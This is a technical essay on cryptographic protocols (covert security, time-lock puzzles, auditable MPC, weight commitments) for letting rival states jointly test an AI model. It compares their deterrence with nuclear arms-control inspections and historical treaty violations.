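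At that level, the protocol takes 20 to 40 percent longer than the best semi-honest garbled circuits. Using two copies doesn't double the time because State A sends only one full circuit, and sending circuits is usually the bottleneck. The certificate is 354 bytes long whatever the size of the computation. In earlier protocols, it took at least 128 bits per gate, or 16 gigabytes for a circuit with a billion gates.

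Even a short certificate can take a lot of computation to check. The outsider has to garble the whole circuit again, which could require a data centre for a large language model. The outsider also needs a description of the circuit, which includes the architecture of State A's model. State A may have agreed to show that architecture only to State B.

### Time-lock puzzles

Garbled circuits are poorly suited to large matrix products, so for an AI model the states would rather apply public verifiability to the preparation of multiplication triples. Damgård and colleagues do this in their compiler for protocols without private inputs. The compiler uses signed transcripts as evidence, and the certificates add almost no work. But each party chooses separately which copies to check, so two states need about 100 copies on average for ε = 9/10, and three would need about 1,000.

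*Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol in which the parties draw a common random number that decides which copy stays closed. A cheater could see the number first and quit, so the parties lock it in a time-lock puzzle, together with the data that opens the seeds of all the other copies. Everyone signs the puzzle and the transcripts before the parties reveal the number. If one party then quits, the others solve the puzzle and make the certificate without it.

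The puzzle is based on repeated squaring. Let N be the product of two secret primes. To find

x^(2ᵀ) modulo N,

someone who doesn't know the primes has to square x T times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. With N = 77, x = 2 and T = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 · 11 can reduce the exponent, 1,024, modulo 6 · 10 = 60. That leaves 4, and 2⁴ = 16 gives the answer in one step. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and use the result to mask the message.

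The puzzle only has to stay unsolved for two rounds of messages. Rivals don't know how fast each other's chips are, but they can allow a generous margin. If an ordinary computer needed an hour to solve the puzzle, a secret chip ten times faster would still need six minutes, while two rounds take less than a second. An honest party has to spend an hour solving it only if there is a dispute.

Faust and colleagues reach ε = 1 − 1/t with t copies, however many parties take part, so five copies give 80 percent. Two states that want ε = 9/10 would need ten joint runs instead of about 100. In the earlier estimate for BERT-base, the preparation would fall from 4.3 hours to about 26 minutes, plus the time to make the puzzle. That could add considerable time, because the parties build the puzzle inside a maliciously secure computation. Under Faust and colleagues' formula for a simple design, a 2,048-bit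 N would take about 1.6 trillion AND gates, but they also outline a much smaller version. The parties must first generate N without anyone learning its factors, but they can do that once, in another secure computation, and reuse the result.

Scholl and colleagues have each party make its own puzzle locally, which takes a single exponentiation and needs no trusted setup. An outsider may then have to solve one puzzle per party, whereas Faust and colleagues' puzzle comes with a short proof of its solution. Scholl and colleagues' method gives ε = 2/3 when applied to SPDZ's preparation, with roughly three times the work of the semi-honest version.

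If a neutral State C takes part and at most one of the three states is corrupt, they don't need puzzles. *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Attema and colleagues, 2022) uses publicly verifiable secret sharing, in which each party splits its secret data among the others and proves that the shares are correct. If a party later quits, the others can reconstruct its data. Dunning reports in *Developing a Multi-Party MPC Compiler with Covert Security and Public Verifiability* that this approach is several orders of magnitude less complex than the 2021 one but tolerates fewer corrupt parties.

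### Forfeited deposits and an outside arbiter

A certificate can trigger an automatic penalty. Hong and colleagues suggest using a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that pays out when someone posts valid proof of cheating. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a separate security definition. Every party pays a deposit in advance and loses it if an honest opponent catches that party cheating. The definition was meant for the internet, where a cheater may have no reputation to lose because it can return under a new name.

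A blockchain can't replay a large computation, so the judge in these protocols checks only one message. If the accuser and the accused can both answer questions, the judge needs to check only a single step, such as one gate of a circuit. To find that step, the two sides can compare their versions of the computation at the midpoint, continue with the half in which they first diverge, and repeat. Thirty rounds are enough to find a single step among a billion. This would also help States A and B, since a neutral government could check one gate on a laptop.

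States can't return under a new name, but a deposit has the advantage that nobody has to decide on a punishment after the event. Its size depends on ε. If a successful cheat is worth G to State A, the deposit D has to satisfy

ε · D > (1 − ε) · G.

The deposit must exceed the value gained by cheating if ε = 1/2, or a ninth of that value if ε = 9/10. For stolen weights worth $9 billion, those thresholds are $9 billion and $1 billion respectively. The states would also need to find a holder for the money that neither could pressure, and they may be unable to price a military advantage.

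In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed "honorific security", which moves the checks for cheating to after the computation. During the computation, the two parties exchange signed, encrypted evidence, including the random numbers they used. If one of them later complains, an outside arbiter decrypts the evidence and publishes a certificate against the cheater. Even counting the time for arbitration, the protocol was up to 2.37 times as fast as comparable covert protocols and up to 13.3 times as fast as maliciously secure ones.

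The arbiter is almost certain to catch a cheat, but only after the run. Dai and colleagues' ideal model gives a cheating party the other side's input immediately and lets it choose the result. In Aumann and Lindell's terms, this resembles the ordinary explicit-cheat formulation with ε close to 1. State A would have strong proof that State B had stolen its model, but State B would still have the model. The guarantees also assume that at most one of the three participants (the two parties and the arbiter) is corrupt.

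### Proving that the result is right

Other countries may care more about whether the published score is correct than about who cheated. They might suspect the two great powers of agreeing to declare a dangerous model safe. Carsten Baum, Ivan Damgård and Claudio Orlandi addressed this kind of problem in 2014 with publicly auditable computation, in which anyone can check the result from a public record even if every party computing it was corrupt.

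Their method extends SPDZ. For each secret number x, the parties post a commitment on a public bulletin board:

C(x) = gˣ · hʳ.

Here g and h are public numbers, and r is a random number that the parties hold in shares, as they do x. The commitment reveals nothing about x. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers, so an auditor can follow every addition without seeing any secrets. Multiplication works too, because Beaver's trick needs only the opened differences d and e and commitments to the triple:

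C(xy) = C(c) · C(b)ᵈ · C(a)ᵉ · gᵈᵉ.

At the end, the auditor holds a commitment to the score. The parties publish the score s and the random number used in the commitment, and the auditor checks that both match it. To pass off a false score, the parties would have to open the commitment to a different value, which would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be infeasible for today's computers. The parties also have to post proofs that the triples were correct, because otherwise they could falsify the result during the preparation.

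Dai and colleagues point out that this audit can't identify a cheater. Each commitment covers a full value rather than one party's share of it, so the auditor can see that the total is wrong but not who changed it. The protocols of Cunningham and colleagues and of Rivinius and colleagues can identify the cheater because they commit to every share, but this requires more data. Even the basic version would need a lot of storage and computation for a large model. At 32 bytes each, commitments to 100 billion weights take up 3.2 terabytes, and the auditor has to repeat the whole computation on commitments.

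A valid certificate proves that a particular state cheated in a copy that the other state checked. Even if there is no certificate, the score may be false, because cheating goes undetected with probability 1 − ε. A successful audit proves that the score follows from the committed inputs, but it doesn't show whether anyone leaked the weights in the process.

### Does publicity make a small ε enough?

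Asharov and Orlandi argue that the fear of public humiliation or legal consequences is so much stronger than the fear of private detection that even a small ε will discourage cheating. They compare three outcomes for State A. Honest behaviour is worth U_h, successful cheating U_c and failed cheating U_f. State A does better by staying honest if

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f) = G / (G + L),

where G = U_c − U_h is the gain from success and L = U_h − U_f is the loss from getting caught. Suppose the gain is 10, and detection costs State A 5 if only State B knows about it and 20 if everyone does. Without certificates ε has to exceed 10/15, or 2/3. With certificates 10/30, or 1/3, is enough.

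The formula supports the weaker claim that publicity lowers the necessary ε. A small ε is enough only if the public loss is much larger than the gain from cheating. For ε = 1/10, it has to be more than nine times the gain. That may be true of a company that would learn a few customer records and lose all its customers, but it is much less obvious for a state that could obtain a rival's most powerful model. Asharov and Orlandi assume that public exposure is worse than private exposure, and they offer no evidence about the size of the loss or the gain.

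The calculation also considers only State A's temptation, not State B's risk. If State A cheats anyway, because it values the prize more than expected or doubts that other countries will react, it succeeds in two out of three attempts at ε = 1/3. State B then has no guarantees left, as Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) stress. A more cautious use of certificates would be to justify ε = 1/2 where the states would otherwise have wanted 9/10, since most of the savings from covert security disappear at 9/10.

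### Who judges, and what if the key was stolen?

Checking a certificate takes no discretion, although cryptographers call the checker a judge. Any government with the program, the circuit and enough computing power will get the same answer. The two states could deposit the program and a hash of the circuit with several other countries before the run, so that neither could later dispute which program and circuit they had agreed to use.

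The response to a valid certificate is a political matter. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto a UN Security Council resolution. An agreement could set up its own commission, but the most important audience would probably be other governments, whose experts could check the certificate for themselves.

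State A's best defence would be to say that someone had stolen its signing key. The proof that nobody can frame an honest state assumes that the state's key is secret. If State B had the key, it could play both sides of a run on its own machines, build a faulty circuit and sign it in State A's name, and the certificate would be valid. Judgement would return the same result as for real cheating. State A could also leak its own key before a run to have an excuse ready.

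The states can make the excuse of a stolen key harder to believe. State A could create a new key for each run inside a sealed device and destroy it afterwards, which would leave little time for a theft. If the machines are at one site, State A's officers could hand over a signed paper copy of a hash of all the records after step 5, before State B publishes anything. A certificate would count only if it matched a hash on paper. State B could then not use a stolen key to invent a run without the officers' cooperation.

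State A could still claim that hackers had infected its machine and made it send a faulty circuit. The paper hash would match, since the machine did send that circuit. No certificate can show who wrote the software that ran on the machine, so the agreement would have to make each state responsible for everything signed with its registered key until it reports the key as lost. An innocent state might then take the blame for a hacker's work, but without that rule, a guilty state could always claim it had been hacked.

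## Does covert security follow the logic of arms-control deterrence?

Arms-control inspections and covert protocols both leave a cheat some chance of success and use the risk of detection as a deterrent. Aumann and Lindell expected a cheat to weigh that risk against the benefits, so they let designers adjust the deterrence factor ε to the circumstances. Governments have made similar calculations about nuclear treaties since the 1960s and have caught each other cheating several times. Their experience only partly supports the analogy, because a treaty violation usually takes months or years to yield an advantage, while a stolen model is useful at once.

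### How nuclear inspectors set their detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. Its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty follow the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Their objective, set out in paragraph 28, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of such diversion "by the risk of early detection".

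A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how long a state would take to make bomb parts from the material. The glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

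According to the booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983), the agency also aimed for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a loss through its accounting of nuclear material, with less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Inspectors used the 5 percent figure only to decide how many samples to take. The true rate of false alarms was far lower, because they investigated every anomaly before drawing a conclusion. Today the agency writes a separate plan for each state, which can include a target for the probability of detection in that state.

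A deterrence factor of 9/10 would match the lower end of the 1983 goal, but nuclear inspectors can reach that level with much less checking. Suppose a store holds 200 fuel assemblies for research reactors, each containing at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. To collect 25 kilograms, a state would have to remove at least 63 assemblies and put dummies in their place. If inspectors measure six at random, and a measurement always exposes a dummy, the chance that they miss all 63 is

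(137/200) · (136/199) · (135/198) · (134/197) · (133/196) · (132/195) ≈ 0.10.

Six measurements out of 200 give a 90 percent chance of detection. But a cheating garbler needs only one faulty circuit, so the other state has to open nine out of ten circuits to get the same chance.

Nuclear accounting works less well for powders and liquids. In 1983 the measurements were uncertain by about 1 percent, so at a plant handling 2,000 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors could not have distinguished a loss of 20 kilograms from a measurement error. The agency adds cameras and seals, but in 1983 it had no way to calculate how much they raised the overall chance of detection. Designers of a covert protocol, by contrast, can prove a minimum value of ε.

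The United States has used a standard called effective verification. As the arms negotiator Paul Nitze explained to the Senate in 1988, this meant being able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The standard tolerates small violations, and it depends as much on the time left to respond as on the probability of detection.

No formula determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Two states negotiating over ε could get stuck in the same way.

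Covert security does, however, mostly avoid a cycle that Daley worries could arise in verifying AI agreements. More assurance requires more access, access exposes secrets, and the inspected state then restricts access, which makes its rival more suspicious. In covert security, the opened circuits contain no secrets, so raising ε from 1/2 to 9/10 takes more computation but doesn't give either state a better view of the other's laboratories.

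### How high does ε have to be?

Let G be what State B would gain by cheating successfully, and P the penalty if State A catches it, both compared with honest behaviour. If a caught cheat learns nothing, as under the strong explicit-cheat formulation, Asharov and Orlandi's condition applies, with P as the loss:

ε > G / (G + P).

Under the ordinary explicit-cheat formulation, State B gets the secret whether or not State A catches it. Its expected gain is then G − εP, and deterrence requires

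ε > G / P.

Since ε is at most 1, no protocol of this weaker kind can deter State B if the prize is worth at least as much as the penalty.

| Value of G | ε if a caught cheat learns nothing | Circuits needed, with ε = 1 − 1/k | ε if a caught cheat keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P/4 | Above 0.20 | 2 | Above 0.25 |
| P/2 | Above 0.33 | 2 | Above 0.50 |
| P | Above 0.50 | 3 | Impossible |
| 4P | Above 0.80 | 6 | Impossible |
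| 9P | Above 0.90 | 11 | Impossible |

If the weights are worth four times the penalty, five circuits give ε = 0.8, which leaves State B indifferent between cheating and complying, so the states need six. In general, they need more than 1 + G/P circuits. With Lindell's later method, in which ε is 1 − 2^(1−k), four circuits are enough for G = 4P and eight for G = 100P. Deterrence can therefore work even when the prize is very valuable, as long as a cheat who is caught learns nothing and the penalty is real.

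Game theorists use the same test. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation if the inspected party can expect to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

State A has to guess both G and P. Suppose it estimates that G is 4P and uses six circuits, but State B values the weights at 10P. State B's expected gain from cheating is 10P/6 − 5P/6, or about 0.83P, so it cheats and has a one in six chance of getting the weights. If the attempt succeeds, State A cannot learn from the run that its estimate was wrong. The IAEA acknowledged a similar problem in 1983. It could inspect more intensively, but it could not know how a state perceived the risk, or how severely other countries would punish a violation.

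G is also smaller than the full value of the weights if State B has other ways to get them. If it already has a 30 percent chance of stealing the model by hacking State A's laboratory, a theft through the protocol adds only 70 percent of that value. The IAEA similarly wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a state set on building a bomb would choose another route, such as leaving the treaty, over secret diversion. Leaving requires three months' notice, which warns other states. This reasoning reassures State A less, because State B could turn to hacking, which gives no warning.

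### Repeated tests and inspection games

An agreement would probably require many tests, since developers keep releasing new models. The theory of inspection games deals with such situations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys games in which an inspector has limited resources and the inspected party can conceal violations, and traces the field back to arms-control studies in the 1960s.

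Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed one of the first inspection games in 1962. In a small version, there are two tests, and State B can check only one. State A may cheat once. It gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 1 if State B catches it, and gets 0 if it stays honest. Both states know whether State B has already used its check.

Let p be the probability that State B checks the first test. If State A cheats in that test, it can expect (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. If it waits, it can cheat safely in the second test whenever State B has used up its check, which gives it an expected gain of p. State B does best by making the two options equally attractive:

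1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3.

State A can then expect to gain 1/3, so it still has an incentive to cheat. The fixed number of checks is the weakness, because State A knows when State B has run out. If State B instead tossed a coin before each test to decide whether to check it, it would still make one check on average, but State A's expected gain would fall to 0. A covert protocol works like the coin toss, since a cheat faces the same risk of being caught in every run, whatever happened in earlier runs.

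It also helps if the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) considers an inspector who announces a random schedule and sticks to it. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes break them. The states commit themselves in a similar way when they agree on a protocol with a known ε. However, a garbler can't see whether the evaluator checks the opened circuits. After years without finding a fault, State B might be tempted to skip the checks to save computing time. If State A suspected this, the agreed ε would no longer deter it.

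How repeated runs change the odds depends on what the cheat wants. State B has to steal the weights only once. Under the strong formulation, each attempt either succeeds or exposes it. If exposure ends the tests for good, its total chance of success is 1 − ε, however many runs the states had planned. If the tests continue after each exposure, State B can keep trying. With ε = 9/10, seven attempts give it slightly more than an even chance:

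1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

On average State A would catch State B nine times before State B succeeded. If State B suffered the full penalty each time, the condition for deterrence would stay the same. But once State B has lost its reputation, further exposures would do little more harm. If only the first exposure hurts, State B can keep trying until it succeeds, and it incurs P only if its first attempt fails. Its expected gain is then G − εP, so deterrence requires ε > G/P, the same condition as if a caught cheat could keep the secret. An agreement that let State B resume testing after an apology would therefore lose the main advantage of the strong formulation.

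A cheat that has to succeed several times faces worse odds. If State B needs j undetected cheats and the first exposure ends the tests, deterrence requires

1 − (1 − ε)^j > G / (G + P).

For G = 4P, an ε of only 1/2 is enough if j is at least 3. Protocols that let a cheater learn at most one extra bit per undetected cheat therefore make theft much less attractive, because stealing even a single 16-bit weight would take 16 undetected cheats.

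Ending the tests can itself be a large part of the penalty. Suppose continued testing is worth v per year to State B, and that it values each year only a fraction δ as much as the year before. Losing all future tests then costs it

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, the loss is 9v, and for weights worth 4v, ε has to exceed 4/13, or about 0.31. With δ = 0.5, the loss is v and ε has to exceed 0.8. A state that expects the AI race to end in a few years has a low δ. Daley notes that a large enough lead might give a state a lasting and decisive advantage, and the leading state would then have little reason to value future cooperation. The loss of future tests also can't deter anyone in the last run of a fixed series.

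### Slow violations and sudden theft

Nuclear safeguards and covert security differ most in how a violation unfolds:

| | Nuclear safeguards | Covert security |
|---|---|---|
| What the checks look for | Missing material or undeclared activity | Departures from the protocol |
| Smallest violation that matters | About one bomb's worth of material | One faulty copy |
| Chance of detection | 90–95% as a goal for accounting in 1983 | At least ε |
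| False alarms | Possible, but inspectors investigate anomalies first | Negligible if machines work and signing keys stay secret |
| Time until detection | Days to a year | Within the run |
| Who responds | The IAEA's board, the Security Council and individual states | The other state, plus outsiders if there is a certificate |
| Can the harm be undone? | Often, until the state has a bomb | Not once the weights have leaked |

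Covert security looks better in several rows. It detects cheating faster than any nuclear inspection, and usually before the cheater has gained anything. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay in detection that an agreement can tolerate. For stolen weights the critical time is practically zero, because State B could copy them to several places within minutes. A protocol with the strong formulation can still meet this requirement, because it stops the run before the weights leak.

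Covert security detects cheating only with probability ε, and cheating that goes undetected during the run is usually never detected. State A can't later open the circuit it has evaluated to look for a fault, because that would expose State B's questions. A state that diverts plutonium can still be caught at the next inventory, because the plutonium is still missing. If each yearly inventory had an independent 90 percent chance of detecting the loss, two would have a 99 percent chance. An ε of 9/10 therefore gives less protection against theft than a 90 percent chance of detection at each inventory gives in nuclear safeguards.

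Arms controllers have usually expected violations to build up slowly. In 1983 the IAEA considered it more likely that a state would divert many small amounts of nuclear material over a long period than a large amount at once. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) likewise warned that incremental violations of missile agreements could alter the military balance. A state that breaks a missile treaty has to develop, test and produce the missiles, and at each stage its rival may notice and still have time to react. Nitze's standard of effective verification relies on the rival having that time.

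Daley applies the same reasoning to secret AI training. If monitors find a prohibited training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". State A would have even fewer options if State B stole its weights. It could punish State B or speed up work on a better model, but it could not deny State B the benefit of the theft. Covert security therefore meets Nitze's standard only if it catches State B before it has the weights.

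### What happens after detection?

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would probably not deter a state unless it also feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He asked "After detection—what?" in a better-known *Foreign Affairs* article in 1961.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains how Iklé distinguished restorative from punitive responses. A restorative response returns both sides to the position they would have been in without the treaty, for instance by building the weapons it had banned. Iklé summed up the cheat's view of such a response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the payoff model, a purely restorative response makes P close to 0, so no ε below 1 is high enough to deter cheating.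 A punitive response goes further, but it also burdens the injured state with higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry. Iklé doubted that democracies would keep this up, partly because people around the world soon forget a violation.

The IAEA itself has limited means of punishment. Its board can call on a state to correct a violation, report the violation to the Security Council, withdraw assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. The 1983 booklet concedes that collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had little effect, and that states are very reluctant to commit to specific sanctions in advance. It considers the reactions of individual states more important.

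What states have actually done after detecting violations varies a lot:

- The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States discovered it in 1983 and kept protesting. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.
- The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme. A suspicious anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not stop it, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.
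- In Iraq, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council imposed harsh disarmament terms, but it could do so because Iraq had just lost a war.
- In North Korea, the IAEA found in 1992 that the government's declaration about its plutonium did not add up. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring about the deal of 1994. North Korea received fuel oil and a promise of new reactors, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
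- In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles on land. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, notes that some people wanted Washington to retaliate by leaving this or other arms-control treaties. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and Russia kept its missile.

The record offers little evidence that detection alone deters a great power. Krasnoyarsk is the best case for deterrence by exposure, but it took six years, and the violation was a building that workers could demolish. The missile case is close to Iklé's restorative response, since leaving the treaty freed both sides from the same limits. These cases can't show how often the prospect of detection deters cheating, because a state that decides not to cheat leaves no violation to detect. Roberts writes that arms-control agreements have secured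 a good deal of compliance from many countries, even though some states signed them intending to cheat.

Accusations also lead to arguments about evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and their doubts damaged trust in later American claims. A certificate of cheating would settle some of these arguments, but it can't make governments act, and Roberts suspects that they sometimes dispute the evidence because this is easier than acting on it.

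Countries also differ in which violations they care about. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in returning North Korea to compliance, and East Asian members cared little about Iraq. If State B stole State A's model, many countries would probably treat it as a problem between the two rivals, and some might be pleased that State A had lost its lead. The penalty would then be mostly what State A could impose alone. Daley recommends agreeing on consequences in advance, such as tightening inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. This would at least give State B a better idea of P.

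### Would a state accept being caught?

Intelligence services steal secrets even though they know the victim may find out. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had copied the personnel records of more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said the United States would have done the same if it could. In 2021 the United States blamed Russian intelligence for breaking into government networks through software made by SolarWinds, and responded by expelling ten diplomats and imposing sanctions. Penalties of that size would hardly deter anyone from stealing a frontier model.

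States may still care about exposure. A state that cheats in a joint test breaks an agreement it has signed and may still want, whereas ordinary espionage breaks no specific promise to the victim. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies then observed fewer Chinese intrusions into Western firms, although the decline had begun the year before. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The promise and the threat of sanctions may have led to some restraint for a few years, but one undetected theft in that time would have been enough to lose a model.

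A government also does not always weigh gain and penalty as a single actor. Diplomats would suffer most from the collapse of the agreement, while an intelligence service would get the credit for obtaining the weights. The model works best if State B's leaders personally approve every attempt to cheat and weigh both the gain and the penalty. State A can't count on that, so it would be unwise to rely on a penalty alone to protect its weights.

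### Deterring a false score

Deterrence fits better when State A is tempted to falsify the score of a dangerous model. If State B detects the cheating, it rejects the score, so State A gains nothing even under the ordinary explicit-cheat formulation. The condition for deterrence is therefore ε > G/(G + P) under either version. Under the weaker, ordinary version, State A could still learn the test questions, and State B would have to write new ones.

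The harm from an undetected false score is also easier to repair. State B can repeat the test next month or compare the result with other evidence about the model. To keep up the deception, State A would have to cheat successfully every time. If six tests each have an ε of 1/2, State A's chance of escaping detection in all of them is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64.

This resembles the slow diversion of nuclear material, in which each step gives inspectors another chance to detect it. The comparison holds only if State B keeps testing the same model, or at least the same dangerous ability, and does not treat a pass as permanent.

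Other countries would also have more reason to react to a falsified score than to the theft of State A's weights. The theft might mainly hurt State A, but a dangerous model that passes its test with a false score could threaten other countries too. Public proof of a falsified score would therefore probably bring a heavier penalty than proof of a theft.

If State A fears a bad score, its safer option is to refuse the test or break off the run. The IAEA similarly hoped to push would-be violators towards open withdrawal. State B wouldn't get a score, but it would know that State A had refused to finish, and it could respond before relying on a false assurance.

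There are exceptions. If a single pass allowed State A to publish the model's weights, State B could not undo the harm by repeating the test. State A might also gain enormously from cheating if failing meant shutting down its most capable model. In those cases the states would need a higher ε, or several successful tests before State A could take any irreversible step.

The states can assign the roles in a garbled-circuit protocol to reflect this difference. If State A garbles the circuit and the oblivious transfers are maliciously secure, deterrence has to protect only the score and State B's questions, not the weights.

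## Can secure computation stop a state from entering a different model?

State A can follow every rule of the protocol and still enter a different model, which cryptographers call input substitution. Neither cryptography nor the threat of exposure prevents this. Suppose State A's real model gives dangerous answers to 300 of State B's 1,000 questions. Before the test, State A's engineers retrain a copy to refuse anything about pathogens, and State A enters the copy. The test counts only 4 dangerous answers, and every MAC check passes.

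### Why a tamer model counts as a valid input

In the ideal model, as Aumann and Lindell describe it, a corrupt party may send the trusted outsider "some other input of the same length". For a neural network, that means the same number of weights in the same format, which a retrained copy has automatically. The outsider computes the right score for the weights it receives, so a maliciously secure run on the tame copy is a correct run.

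A better protocol for the same function can't stop a state from entering a different model. Suppose an honest state has only ever owned the tame model W′, while a dishonest state also owns the dangerous model W but enters W′. Both run the same software on the same input, so State B receives messages with exactly the same distribution from either. Any test State B used would therefore reject the honest state as often as the dishonest one.

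Input substitution doesn't count as cheating under covert security, because a protocol that accused anyone who entered W′ would also accuse a state that entered it honestly. In Aumann and Lindell's covert ideal model, choosing an input is separate from the instruction to cheat, and ε applies only to that instruction. Xue and colleagues list ten ways to attack a system like their protected module. Their design stops eight, but input substitution is not among those eight because the ideal model permits it.

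### Writing a commitment into the function

The states can get further by changing the function. Before the test, State A publishes a commitment C = Commit(W, r), where r is a random string. The states then compute

f_C(W′, r′, Q) = the score of W′ on Q if Commit(W′, r′) = C, and "reject" otherwise.

An honest owner of W′ would have published a different commitment, so State B can now tell the two imagined states apart. State A can still enter W′, but the run will be rejected unless State A can open C a second way, which a good commitment scheme makes infeasible.

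*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) uses this construction for a related problem, in which a small committee computes on behalf of a larger group and corrupt members might alter the shares they hold. The committee's function contains published commitments to the shares and checks the openings against them before it reconstructs the inputs and computes the result.

Publishing a commitment does not stop State A from entering a different model unless the states check the commitment against its input. State A could otherwise publish a hash of W and then share out W′. The check has to use the numbers that the protocol computes on, and those exist only as shares.

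### What does it cost to hash 7 billion weights?

The obvious check is to recompute a hash of the weights inside the protocol. With 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model has 112 billion bits. The standard hash function SHA-3, in its 256-bit version, takes in 1,088 bits per step, and each step needs 24 · 1,600 = 38,400 AND gates. The whole model needs

(112 · 10⁹ / 1,088) · 38,400 ≈ 4 · 10¹² AND gates.

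Semi-honest garbled circuits typically use 32 bytes per gate, so the garbler would send about 126 terabytes. That would take about 12 days at one gigabit per second.

The states would need to hash the model's weights inside MPC only once per test. The hash sends as much data as generating 20,000 tokens with BumbleBee, so in a test of one million tokens it would add about 2 percent to the semi-honest traffic. *Cats or Croissants?* (Dalskov, 2020) says hashing inside MPC has prohibitive overhead, which is true for a user who wants a single answer.

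Distance can make hashing much slower. SHA-3 processes its input one step at a time, and a protocol based on secret sharing needs a round of messages for each of the 24 layers in each step. Hashing 7 billion weights would take about 2.5 billion rounds, or more than four years at the 55 milliseconds between Washington and Beijing. The states could avoid most of this delay by hashing many blocks of weights in parallel and then hashing the results.

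### Checking the weights at one random point

In 2024, a framework called Arc did away with recomputing the commitment. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, treat the weights w₁ to w_d as the coefficients of a polynomial:

g(z) = w₁z + w₂z² + … + w_d z^d.

State A publishes a short commitment to g in advance. During the run, the check has four steps:

1. State A shares its weights and a random mask ω, and also commits to ω.
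2. The states jointly draw a random number β.
3. They compute shares of ρ = ω + g(β) and open ρ.
4. State A sends a short proof that the committed polynomial plus the committed mask equals ρ at the point β.

Since β is public, each state can compute the sums in the third step on its own machine, and the states exchange messages only to open ρ. The mask keeps ρ from revealing anything about the weights.

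If the weights are 3, 5 and 2 modulo 101 and β is 4, then g(4) without the mask is 12 + 80 + 128 = 220, which is 18 modulo 101. If State A shares 3, 5 and 1 instead, the states get 156, which is 55 modulo 101, and State A can't prove that the committed polynomial has that value. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so a false model passes with probability at most d/p. With 7 billion weights and the 253-bit prime p that Arc uses, this probability is practically zero. As with the random coefficients in the MAC check, the states must draw β only after State A has shared the weights.

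The commitment scheme in Arc also needs public parameters derived from a secret number. Anyone who knows the number can prove false values, so the two states would have to generate the parameters together without either learning the number.

Lycklama and colleagues compared this check with SHA-3 and with Pedersen commitments, which have the form gˣ · hʳ described earlier and each cover one weight. The table shows results for a BERT model with 85 million parameters, trained by three semi-honest parties on a local network. Without any checks, they took 5.4 days to make one pass through the training data.

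| Method | Time added to one training pass | Record kept for each later prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1.1 days | 608 bytes |
| Pedersen commitments | 16 weeks | 11 GB |
| Polynomial check | 11 minutes | 720 bytes |

Pedersen commitments would take less than 16 weeks in an arms control test. Most of that time went into creating the commitments inside the protocol, but State A knows its own weights and could create them on its own computers. Storage would still be a burden, at roughly 900 gigabytes for 7 billion weights.

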